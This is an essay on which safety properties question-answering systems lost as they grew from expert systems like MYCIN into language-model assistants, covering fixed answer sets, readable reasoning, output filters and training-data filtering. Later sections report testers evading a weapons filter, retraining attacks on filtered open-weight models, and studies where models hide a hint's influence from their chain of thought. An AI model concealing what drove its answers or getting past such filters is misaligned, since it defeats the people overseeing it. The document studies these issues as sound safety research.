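# Which safety properties question-answering systems lost as they became general

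## From expert systems to assistants, and how to tell why a property was lost

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question and returns an answer. Researchers have built such programs since about 1960, from a baseball database that took its questions on punched cards to chatbots that write essays and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. As the programs became able to answer far more questions, they lost several features that had limited the harm a wrong answer could do: a fixed set of answers, reasoning that a person could read, visible sources, no ability to act, and no memory from one question to the next. Some of these losses may have been necessary for greater ability. Others happened because a company released a product without the feature, and a few of the features were never as reliable in the old systems as they now seem. Telling these cases apart requires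 knowing roughly how each kind of system arrives at an answer.

### How each kind of system produces an answer

The oldest branch is the database front end, which translates an English question into a search of stored records. In *Baseball* (1961), Green, Wolf and colleagues described an early one called BASEBALL. The program looked up each word of the question in a dictionary, worked out the phrases, and reduced the question to a short list of requirements. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. The program then searched one season of American League results for games that matched every entry and printed what it found, or NO DATA. It also printed the list of requirements, so a questioner could see whether it had misread the question.

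LUNAR did the same kind of job for geologists with questions about the Apollo 11 moon rocks. It turned each English sentence into a small throwaway program and ran it on a table of 13,000 chemical analyses (Woods, 1978, *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*). In a 1971 demonstration, it answered 78% of the questions correctly.

Expert systems replaced the front ends' table of facts with specialists' rules of thumb. MYCIN, a Stanford project of the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and which drugs to treat them with. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the makers' book about it, describes two main parts, a knowledge base of if-then rules and an inference engine that chained the rules together. The engine mostly worked backwards from a conclusion it had to establish to the facts that would support it, and prompted the physician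 for any that were missing.

A web search engine downloads pages, indexes their words, and returns a ranked list of pages that other people wrote, without composing an answer itself. Brin and Page described the Google prototype this way in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* in 1998, when its database held at least 24 million pages. The user still had to open the pages and find the answer. Some early definitions of question answering would exclude such a system. Cordell Green (not the Green who worked on the baseball program) and Raphael thought question-answering systems differed from fact retrieval in being able to deduce an answer that nobody had stored. The broader definition rightly includes search engines, because many people used them for the questions they now ask an assistant.

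Watson went back to producing the answer itself. IBM built it to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how it weighed many candidate answers and buzzed in only when its confidence in the best one was high enough. Watson beat two human champions on television in 2011.

Extractive reading systems had the narrower job of marking the words in a given passage that answer a question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) supplied 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. One of its passages explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and a system asked what causes precipitation to fall should copy out the single word "gravity". A 2018 version of the dataset, which *Two Kinds of Recall* (2023) describes, added questions that could not be answered from the passage and the option of responding "no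 answer". DrQA, the system in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), added a search step that found likely articles in the whole of Wikipedia before the system picked out the words.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it answers by generating text piece by piece. It has no passage to copy from unless someone supplies one. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) objected early to using such models for search because predicting words from their context does not tie the output to any stored fact or source.

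Companies then train a language model further and offer it to the public as a conversational product, called an assistant. The model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools that let it take a series of actions towards a task. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines "advanced AI assistants" as systems whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, which makes them agents in the sense used here. It contrasts them with early versions of Siri and Alexa, which used narrow AI for tasks such as identifying the type of request a user had made.

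### Base models and post-training

Training a language model has two phases, and it matters which one removed a property. Researchers can examine both in unusual detail in Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model as it stood after every stage, together with the training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, first trained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and factual knowledge, and then, in a shorter run, on long documents. A base model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write five more questions in the same style, since either could plausibly follow on a web page.

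Post-training turns a base model into one that follows instructions. The Olmo team used three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples of good responses. In direct preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of responses and learns to favour the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and earns a reward when the result passes a check, such as whether its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The team used a single base model to make a Think variant, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and an Instruct variant, which answers directly. They also made RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

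For the larger Think model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. A developer who wants different behaviour can often redo only the post-training. This is a reason to scrutinise any claim that a company could not have kept a property that post-training removed.

The phases overlap, though. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and examples of step-by-step thinking midway through base-model training, to prepare the model for later training. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already had a little training in what an assistant does, so a comparison of "before" and "after" will understate the effect of such material.

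### Safety properties and accuracy

A safety property is a feature of a system's design that limits possible harm even when the system's answers are wrong. Two equally accurate systems can differ in such a property. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary quiz systems, each of which would get 40 of every 100 questions right if it answered them all. The first system's confidence scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, while the second's are no better than chance. If each system answers only the 50 questions on which its confidence is highest, the first gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while the second gives, on average, 20 right and 30 wrong, three times as many wrong answers as the first.

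Other safety properties limit the harm a wrong answer can do rather than preventing the answer. A program that can only print advice may print terrible advice, but a person still has to act on it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter of the MYCIN team's book, points out that physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of what they do, and so must understand why a consultant program recommends a drug. A physician using MYCIN could type WHY or HOW to see the rules behind a question or a conclusion. These explanations didn't make the rules more accurate, but they gave someone who knew medicine a chance to catch a bad rule before a patient took the drug.

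A more accurate system can also be more dangerous. Suppose a new version makes half as many mistakes, but its mistakes delete files, while the old version's mistakes only appeared on a screen. Whether the new version is better depends on how much the deleted files matter.

### Two senses of "general"

Saying that question-answering systems became general can mean that they came to handle more kinds of questions or more kinds of tasks.

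The older sense of "general" concerns the questions a system can answer. Cordell Green, in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*, called a system special-purpose if its class of questions was small, completely specified in advance, and confined to one subject. BASEBALL was one of his examples. A general system would allow arbitrary subjects, arbitrary questions, and questions that needed facts from several subjects at once. His own program, QA3, aimed at this by storing facts as statements in formal logic and treating each question as a theorem to prove. Given that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal, it could answer the question "Who is an animal?" QA3 could be extended to a new subject by adding statements, without changing the program.

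Gabriel and colleagues also describe systems that perform tasks. These systems summarise, plan and use tools, with more autonomy and a wider scope of action than Siri or Alexa. Woods describes an early step towards this kind of generality, a 1970s program called TRIPSYS, which was designed to handle requests such as planning a trip to San Diego for two people and estimating the cost.

The two kinds of generality put different properties at risk. QA3 could in principle take on any subject, but it only printed answers. When its search showed that the stored facts did not settle a question either way, it returned INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION. Widening the range of subjects did not by itself remove QA3's ability to decline or the proof behind each answer. This does not show that a modern assistant could keep both as easily, because a fair comparison has to hold ability constant. Somebody had to enter,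 in logical notation, every fact that QA3 used, and the program could have answered almost nothing that people now ask.

### Capability loss or product decision

The loss of a property is a capability loss if no known system of equal ability keeps that property. It is a product decision if the makers could run or train the same model with the property but shipped it without. Sometimes neither label fits, because the older system never fully had the property.

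This last possibility is easy to overlook because people are nostalgic about old systems. LUNAR is a convenient example of a program that answered questions, but it also let users change the database by typing a request in English. Hardly anyone depended on the early systems, so a clean safety record is little evidence that their design was safe. Woods concedes that LUNAR was never fully tested in real operational use. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book, the team had meant to try their program on hospital wards but never did.

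Capability loss is the hardest verdict to establish because it requires that no comparable system keeps the property. A single counterexample disproves it, and it can hold only as of a particular date. Showing that the loss was a product decision takes just one working system that keeps the property, but that system has to match the shipped product in ability, and the match is rarely exact. Keeping the property might lower a benchmark score by a few points or add a few seconds of waiting. If the loss in performance is small, the maker still had a choice, but calling it a choice is a stretch if the system would lose most of what people use it for. Between those extremes, the verdict is a matter of degree.

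Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Researchers can compare one model at successive stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) does this with 13 versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model to find the stage at which its answers become more alike. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows Olmo 3, its predecessor OLMo 2 and another model, Apertus 1.5, from stage to stage. OLMo 2 went through preference training before reinforcement learning, and Apertus went through it afterwards. If an effect appears with preference training in both models, it is hard to attribute to the order of the stages.

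Comparisons of this kind show where a property was lost but don't fully explain why. Post-training also adds ability, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that improvements increasingly come from this phase. A property that disappears in post-training might therefore have been lost in exchange for ability. Testing this requires another training run that aims for the same ability while trying to keep the property. The evidence also comes mostly from small, open models, so applying a result to the largest commercial products is an inference. Ettinger and colleagues note that even some models with downloadable final weights, such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, have no public base version.

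A cleaner comparison takes a single finished model and switches one feature on and off. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tested the Think models this way, running them first normally and then with an empty thinking section already filled in, so that they went straight to the answer. The weights were the same both times, so any difference came from whether the models wrote out their reasoning. If a feature that provides a safety property can be switched on or off like this with little loss of ability, shipping the product with it off is clearly a product decision.

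Dated product announcements show when a change reached the public and what the company said it wanted, but they are weak evidence about the mechanism behind the change. In 2021, Google presented two systems that suggested a move from lists of pages towards conversational answers. LaMDA was a language model for open-ended dialogue, and MUM was a system for complex searches. Shah and Bender had only a demonstration and a blog post to assess, and they called the details sketchy. They also complained that a related research proposal offered no evidence that anyone had been asking for a search engine that answers like an expert. Announcements also seldom mention the alternatives a company rejected.

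Finally, some surviving products still have the property. Extractive readers, for example, remained in use after language models arrived. *Two Kinds of Recall* reports that people often used models trained on the SQuAD questions as ready-made components. A surviving product shows that the property is feasible and that somebody still wants it. It shows that more general systems lost the property through a product decision only if it can do what those systems do. An extractive reader cannot, because it can return only words from its passage.

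The table lists the nine properties to which the test applies, each with the older system that showed it best.

| Property | System | How it appeared there |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn from a fixed set | MYCIN | The possible culprits came from a list of 120 organisms |
| Reasoning that a person could read and check | MYCIN | Typing WHY or HOW displayed the rules in use |
| Declining to answer when confidence was low | Watson | It stayed silent when its confidence was too low |
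| Answers that showed where they came from | Google's 1998 prototype | Each result was a page that the user could open |
| A scope small enough to test and repair | LUNAR | Its makers traced 12% of questions in the 1971 demonstration to clerical slips such as faulty dictionary entries |
| Text that was read as data and never as instructions | Extractive readers | The passage served only as a supply of possible answers |
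| Answering without acting | MYCIN | It gave advice, and a physician decided what to do |
| No memory or goals between questions | BASEBALL | It matched each question against the same stored season |
| Answers that did not adapt to please the asker | BASEBALL | The list of requirements and the stored results fixed the answer |

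## Answers drawn from a fixed set

MYCIN could name only bacteria that its developers had entered. Each piece of information in the program had a specified type of value: yes or no, a number, a member of a list, or anything at all. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that an organism's identity had to come from a single list of all the bacteria the program covered. Each organism also had a rule listing the drugs that might work against it, with the probability that a sample from Stanford's hospital would respond to each drug in the laboratory. The rule for *Pseudomonas* listed five drugs, with probabilities from 0.64 to 0.96.

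A recommendation could combine several drugs. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes a later version of the program that looked for the fewest drugs that would cover the likely organisms. There were more possible combinations than drugs, but none could include a drug that wasn't on the lists.

Expert systems commonly chose their answers from a fixed set. Clancey (1985), in *Heuristic Classification*, analysed a dozen expert systems and found that they selected from solutions their makers had listed beforehand. Other expert systems constructed new solutions, and Clancey classed these separately.

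Search engines and extractive readers had no such list, but they too could return only existing text. Even Watson, which covered far more subjects than MYCIN, chose among candidate answers it had found in its stored sources.

### Counting the possible answers

Suppose an extractive reader has a passage of 120 words. An answer can start at any word and end at that word or any later one, so there are 120 possible extracts that start at the first word, 119 that start at the second, and so on down to one, for a total of 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260. At five seconds each, a person could check them all in about ten hours. Reading the passage once would be much quicker and would cover the text of every extract, but an extract can leave out a word that matters. For example, a leaflet with the warning "do not take with alcohol" also contains "take with alcohol".

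A smaller set is easier to check, but it may leave out the right answer. This happened with the early system that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for the SQuAD questions. Because the number of extracts grows with the square of the text's length, they limited the system to complete grammatical phrases. Only 77.3% of the correct answers were such phrases, so the system could not get the rest right.

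A language model builds its answer one token at a time. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible outputs that are 100 tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^400 made sense, there would be 10^70 left, too many for any person or computer to go through in advance.

A large set of possible answers can still be safe. A calculator can display more numbers than anyone could check, but they are all numbers, and its makers can prove properties of the method it uses to compute them. The language model's set is far more varied. It contains practically everything anyone could write in 100 tokens, including a correct prescription and the same prescription with ten times the dose.

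### Harmful answers in a fixed set

A fixed list can still contain harmful answers, as MYCIN's did. After ranking the drugs, the program applied rules to screen out unsuitable ones, such as tetracycline for young children, whose bones and teeth are still developing. Shortliffe acknowledges that the procedure could still recommend a mildly contraindicated drug if the other evidence strongly favoured it. Vetting the list in advance would not have prevented this, because whether a drug is suitable depends on the patient.

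Gaps in the list could do harm as well. Clancey points out that the right answer may not be among the solutions a program can choose from. Two drugs, amikacin and tobramycin, were not yet available when MYCIN's makers wrote the *Pseudomonas* rule in 1974, and the program could not suggest them until somebody updated it. At one stage MYCIN covered only three kinds of infection and handled every other kind as if it were bacteremia, an infection of the bloodstream.

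The objection is even stronger for search engines. Nobody had read the millions of pages in Google's 1998 prototype, and a page of dangerous instructions belonged to the set like any other page. The set was fixed only in the sense that the engine added no text of its own.

A fixed set let a system's makers inspect every component of an answer and permanently remove any of them, though it did not make the answers safe. If MYCIN's team deleted a drug from all the program's lists, MYCIN could never recommend it again, whatever a physician typed. A search company could likewise delete a page from its index, although it would usually have to learn about the page first.

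### From copying to writing

Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the extractive format because extracts are easier to mark than free-form answers, not for safety. Other researchers soon complained about the restriction. *RACE* (2017), which introduced a set of reading questions taken from examinations, called it potentially unrealistic and unintuitive even for people. As evidence, it cited human scores of 80.3% on SQuAD and only 46.5% on NewsQA, a similar dataset built from CNN articles.

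Google's T5 could answer questions without being given a passage. Google first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text from a huge collection of web pages. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, then trained it further on questions and answers, with no documents to consult. They compared this to a closed-book exam, since the model had to answer from what its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had retained.

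Larger T5 models did better. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1 for a model with 220 million parameters to 50.1 for one with 11 billion, and extra training on names and dates raised it further. On one of three benchmarks, the best T5 model scored slightly higher than the best system that looked answers up, 42.8 to 42.4. It scored lower on the other two, 35.2 to 41.5 and 51.9 to 57.9.

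Some of that gap came from the marking. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that the automatic procedure had marked wrong and found that only 62% were definitely wrong. Others were correct but worded differently from the key, or missing from it. The automatic marking that had made extracts convenient in 2016 was now distorting the comparison.

Roberts and colleagues also identified what was lost with the new method. When T5 was unsure, it produced realistic-looking but false answers. Asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch, it answered "confetti" instead of the expected "warmth". The researchers also warned that nobody could explicitly update or remove knowledge once the model had learned it, whereas MYCIN's makers could do both by editing a list.

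OpenAI's GPT-3, released later in 2020, didn't need the additional training on questions. A user could put a few examples of a task in the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern. This let one program answer trivia, translate sentences and correct grammar, tasks that had each required a separate program.

Writing answers instead of copying them raised scores on trivia tests by a few points, but the much larger gain was the ability to do tasks that an extractive reader cannot do, however accurate it becomes. A model that writes can combine several documents that disagree, translate a letter that nobody else has seen, write code for a customer's particular database, or work out an answer that appears in no document.

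### Filtering the output

Developers have tried to regain some of the control that a fixed set of answers gave them. One method is an output filter, a separate program that checks the model's text and blocks some of it. Unlike MYCIN's lists, which specified the answers the system could give, a filter specifies only what to block, so any other text can still reach the user.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to stop its models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage checks every conversation using numbers that the model already computes while it writes, so it needs very little extra computation. Suspicious conversations go to a second stage, which adds a language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. This stage needs more computation, but most conversations never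 reach it.

Both stages assess the question and answer together. Anthropic's previous system checked them separately, and testers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. An earlier design that also judged the two together cut the testers' rate of serious successes by about half compared with the older kind of filter.

On Anthropic's real traffic, the finished filter flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of the first version that judged question and answer together. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, but none found a single method that drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

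These are good results, but they cover one family of dangers. The filter isn't designed to stop a plausible answer that gives the wrong dose of an antibiotic, which would be a much more ordinary way for an assistant to hurt someone. Eight questions and a limited number of testers also can't establish that no method exists, and Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust. An output filter works only while the company runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it without the filter.

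### Leaving dangerous material out of training

For open-weight models, a more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used a language model to list keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. Their strict filter discarded every such document, which removed 8.42% of the data in the main phase of training.

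In the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to review the documents that the keywords had flagged and keep those that seemed harmless. This reduced the share discarded in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. On one form of the test for dangerous knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added in post-training within a few hundred.

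O'Brien and colleagues make only limited claims about how much protection this offers. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think obtaining good training material would be harder, since the documents and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble. Their models were also small, and weaker than other open models of similar size.

A more basic weakness is that a filtered model answered well when the researchers gave it a scientific abstract containing the answer. An assistant with web search can find such text itself, so removing knowledge from its parameters doesn't remove that knowledge from the set of possible answers. Another technique, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text.

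The Chinese company Moonshot applied data filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. According to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general programming ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the filtering. InternetUA adds that the filtered model still outperformed the previous version, so filtering removed only part of the improvement.

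O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which may explain why it worked so much better in biology. Hacking probably falls between the two. Some of it depends on specialised facts, but much of it is skill at reading code and noticing mistakes, which a good programming model needs anyway. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is correct.

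### Narrower outputs and narrower models

A maker can also restore a fixed set directly by constraining the output format. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model can set the probability of every unwanted token to zero, so that the model can only complete one of the permitted answers. If the permitted answers are MYCIN's 120 organisms, there are again only 120 possible outputs, whatever the model learned in training. Since 2024, OpenAI has offered developers a feature for constraining output formats.

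The guarantee covers only the form of the answer, which may still be wrong. It is also lost if the format includes a free-text field, as many do. Still, for a question with a known list of answers, this fully restores the old property, and a far more capable program makes the choice. O'Brien and colleagues used language models in much the same way for part of their testing, measuring the probability a model assigned to each listed answer instead of having it write one.

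A more ambitious idea is to make the model itself narrow, so that a coding assistant, for instance, can handle code and little else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found two obstacles. The first is that a narrow skill may require broad training. They trained small neural networks on an artificial task, deciding whether the number of ones among 16 binary digits was odd or even. Of 40 networks also trained on the same problem for four separate groups of four digits, 27 learned the full task. None of those trained only on the full task learned it, even after two billion examples.

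The easier problems apparently served as steps towards the harder one. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and point out that some narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. But if real skills build on each other in this way, a company may have to train a general model even when it wants only a narrow one.

The second obstacle is that skills aren't stored in separate parts of a network. Michaud and colleagues tried to turn a small general language model into a specialist in the programming language Python by deleting the parts that seemed least relevant and then retraining it briefly. This took less data than training a specialist from scratch. However, deleting parts at random worked about as well, so the method had not found a distinct part of the network that handled Python. They also didn't test whether the specialist had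 lost its other skills, which is what matters most for safety.

Even if a model knew only Python, its answers would not come from a fixed set. It would still select each token from its whole vocabulary, and it could write a harmful program as well as a useful one.

### How much of the loss was unavoidable

Restricting a system to a fixed set of answers clearly makes it less capable at translation, programming and most writing. In these tasks the user wants text that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can have put it on a list, and better engineering won't change that.

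When a question has a short list of possible answers, a current language model can be restricted to that list. A hospital can use one this way to pick an organism, and a tax office can use one to pick a form. A maker that gives these users an open chat box instead is making a product decision. Factual questions fall between these and open-ended tasks. In 2020, systems that looked answers up still beat T5 on two of three benchmarks, so a company that only wanted to answer trivia had little reason to stop using stored text. But companies wanted one product for all these uses, and a product that also writes letters and code cannot be limited to quoting stored text.

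Makers can also largely choose whether to add the substitutes. Anthropic's filter flags one conversation in 2,000, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training, so a company would struggle to argue that either is incompatible with a capable model. MYCIN's makers could read everything the program could recommend before a physician used it, and neither method restores that ability.

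## Reasoning that a person could read and check

MYCIN could print its rules in English, so its makers and the physicians who consulted it could read its reasoning as well as its list of possible answers.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Shortliffe describes how MYCIN reasoned backward from a rule that called for treatment if the patient had an organism requiring it. To apply that rule, the program had to determine whether any organism was causing significant disease. Another rule treated an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. MYCIN had no rule for working out where a sample came from, so it asked the physician. For most of its questions, MYCIN could therefore report why it was asking, by giving the rule it was trying to apply.

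Few of the rules were certain, so MYCIN gave each conclusion a certainty factor from −1 (disproved) to +1 (known to be true), using arithmetic that anyone could redo by hand. For a rule with several conditions, it multiplied the certainty of the weakest condition by the factor that the specialist had given the rule. One rule, with a factor of 0.8, assigned an organism to the family Enterobacteriaceae if it was gram-negative (a result of a standard stain), rod-shaped and aerobic. If those three facts had certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the conclusion got 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A second rule that supported the same conclusion with 0.5 would close half the remaining gap to 1, for a total of 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

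### The WHY and HOW commands

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces part of a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. Question 23 was whether Smith was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. Instead of answering, the physician typed WHY three times, and each time MYCIN went one step further up the chain:

1. If Smith was not a compromised host, then Smith was definitely not immunosuppressed (Rule 343).
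2. If Smith was not immunosuppressed, then Smith had definitely not received corticosteroids (Rule 395).
3. If Smith was receiving corticosteroids, there was evidence for certain bacteria, including *E. coli* (0.4) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) (Rule 543).

Rule 543, which Clancey calls the steroids rule, had three other conditions: the infection was meningitis, it was bacterial, and only circumstantial evidence was available. MYCIN listed these as already established.

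The physician then answered no, which ruled out steroids and therefore the evidence from Rule 543, although MYCIN had never asked about steroids directly. A physician who had forgotten that Smith was taking them could have caught the mistake by reading the chain of reasoning. After the consultation, the physician could also ask whether MYCIN had considered steroids, and it replied that it had used Rule 395 to conclude there were none.

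MYCIN's HOW command traced a conclusion back to its sources. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which a physician asks how MYCIN determined whether an organism needs oxygen. MYCIN cites Rule 27 and the certainty that the rule contributed. When the physician asks how it got the result of the stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

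To answer such queries, MYCIN kept a record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried, and, for each rule that failed, the condition that caused the failure. It produced its explanations in English by filling in templates attached to the 60 or so basic functions its programmers used to build the rules. The explanation therefore came from the same code that had produced the conclusion. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) points out that explanations typed in advance are less reliable, because a programmer can change the program and forget to change the text.

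The commands at first covered only part of MYCIN. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, MYCIN's makers originally wrote the procedure for choosing drugs as ordinary program code, so the system couldn't justify a prescription the way it justified a diagnosis. They had to rewrite that procedure before MYCIN could justify its prescriptions.

### What the rules left out

The trace was faithful, meaning it reported the steps that actually produced the answer, but it was incomplete. Clancey discovered how much was missing when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules.

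The rule against giving tetracycline to young children, for example, included an age limit of eight but not the reason for it, which is that the drug permanently discolours the teeth. A physician who knows this can decide to accept stained teeth if no other drug will save a child's life. Somebody who has only the rule can't make that decision, because they don't know how serious the harm from breaking it would be.

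MYCIN also could not give a good explanation of why it asked one question before another. It tried the rules for a goal simply in the order in which people had entered them. Whoever wrote a rule often had a good medical reason for the order of its conditions, but the program did not record that reason. Clancey found that MYCIN's certainty factors generally mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment, so a reader would have been wrong to treat 0.4 as a probability.

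*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, describes MYCIN's explanations as accurate for only part of its reasoning. A physician who wanted the whole argument had to display every rule involved. Human experts were not much better at explaining their reasoning, since physicians very often couldn't justify rules they followed when Clancey's team asked them to.

Swartout tried to supply the missing reasons. He worked with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high, but could not explain why high calcium mattered. Programmers leave such reasons out because the program works without them. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

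His system, XPLAIN, used a second program to write the adviser. That program started with medical facts, such as that low potassium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, and general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something in the patient worsens its harmful effects. As it turned these into code, it recorded which fact and principle led to each step. When a user asked why the adviser needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase the risk of that rhythm, so the adviser would lower the dose if potassium was low.

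This was an improvement, but somebody had to write out every fact and principle. XPLAIN reproduced the main parts of one existing program and covered only three of the conditions that make patients more sensitive to digitalis. Doing the same for every subject people now raise with an assistant would be hopeless.

### Why a neural network has no such trace

Anyone who has a language model's weights can inspect its reasoning in one sense, by recording every multiplication and addition that leads to an answer. The record is completely accurate, but it consists of many billions of unlabeled numbers.

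MYCIN's internal records were readable because its programmers had attached an English phrase to every function and every medical quantity in the rules. Programmers don't write such phrases for a neural network, because they don't choose what its individual numbers stand for. Training adjusts the numbers all together to improve the network's predictions, and one number may contribute to many unrelated skills. Watson was in between, because its evidence profiles showed how much each kind of evidence had counted towards an answer.

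Interpretability research tries to work out afterwards what the numbers inside a model mean. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something specific in a model's internal state. Another is ablation, in which researchers remove part of that state and see whether the output changes. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used such methods on three open-weight models. When the models reasoned about security flaws in software, the researchers found signs of the relevant information inside them and evidence that it influenced the answers. In a second study, they gave the models factual questions with a hint from an authority. Seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism by which the hint changed the answer.

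Researchers can therefore sometimes establish that a model has represented a fact, but they can't produce anything like the chain from Rule 343 to Rule 543 for an arbitrary answer. For example, the first stage of Anthropic's weapons filter already uses a model's internal numbers to flag suspicious conversations, but a flag doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

As of late 2026, no known system with a modern assistant's abilities has a trace like MYCIN's, so this is a capability loss. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a partial exception, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short program and an ordinary interpreter runs it to get the answer. Everything after the translation is as checkable as MYCIN's rules. The method works only for questions that can be turned into a program, and the translation itself is still opaque.

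### Reasoning in ordinary language

Chain of thought brought back something that looks much like MYCIN's explanations, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that language models write out their reasoning mainly because doing so improves their performance. A model that has written down an intermediate result can use it in the next step.

A chain of thought is in some ways better than MYCIN's trace. An assistant asked about tetracycline for a six-year-old can mention the effect on teeth, which MYCIN could not, and nobody has to enter the justification by hand. However, MYCIN printed the rules it had applied, whereas a chain of thought is text generated by the same network that writes the answer. The design doesn't guarantee that this text includes whatever decided the answer.

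Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 39%. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more often, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

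Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint. Overall it had in 69.7% of cases, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. The type of hint made a large difference:

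| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

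The models mentioned rule-breaking more readily than social pressure. This is reassuring for someone watching for cheating, but less so for someone worried that an assistant is just agreeing with an authority.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. A second way of judging the same answers, which searched for keywords before consulting three other models, raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6% and the figure for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%.

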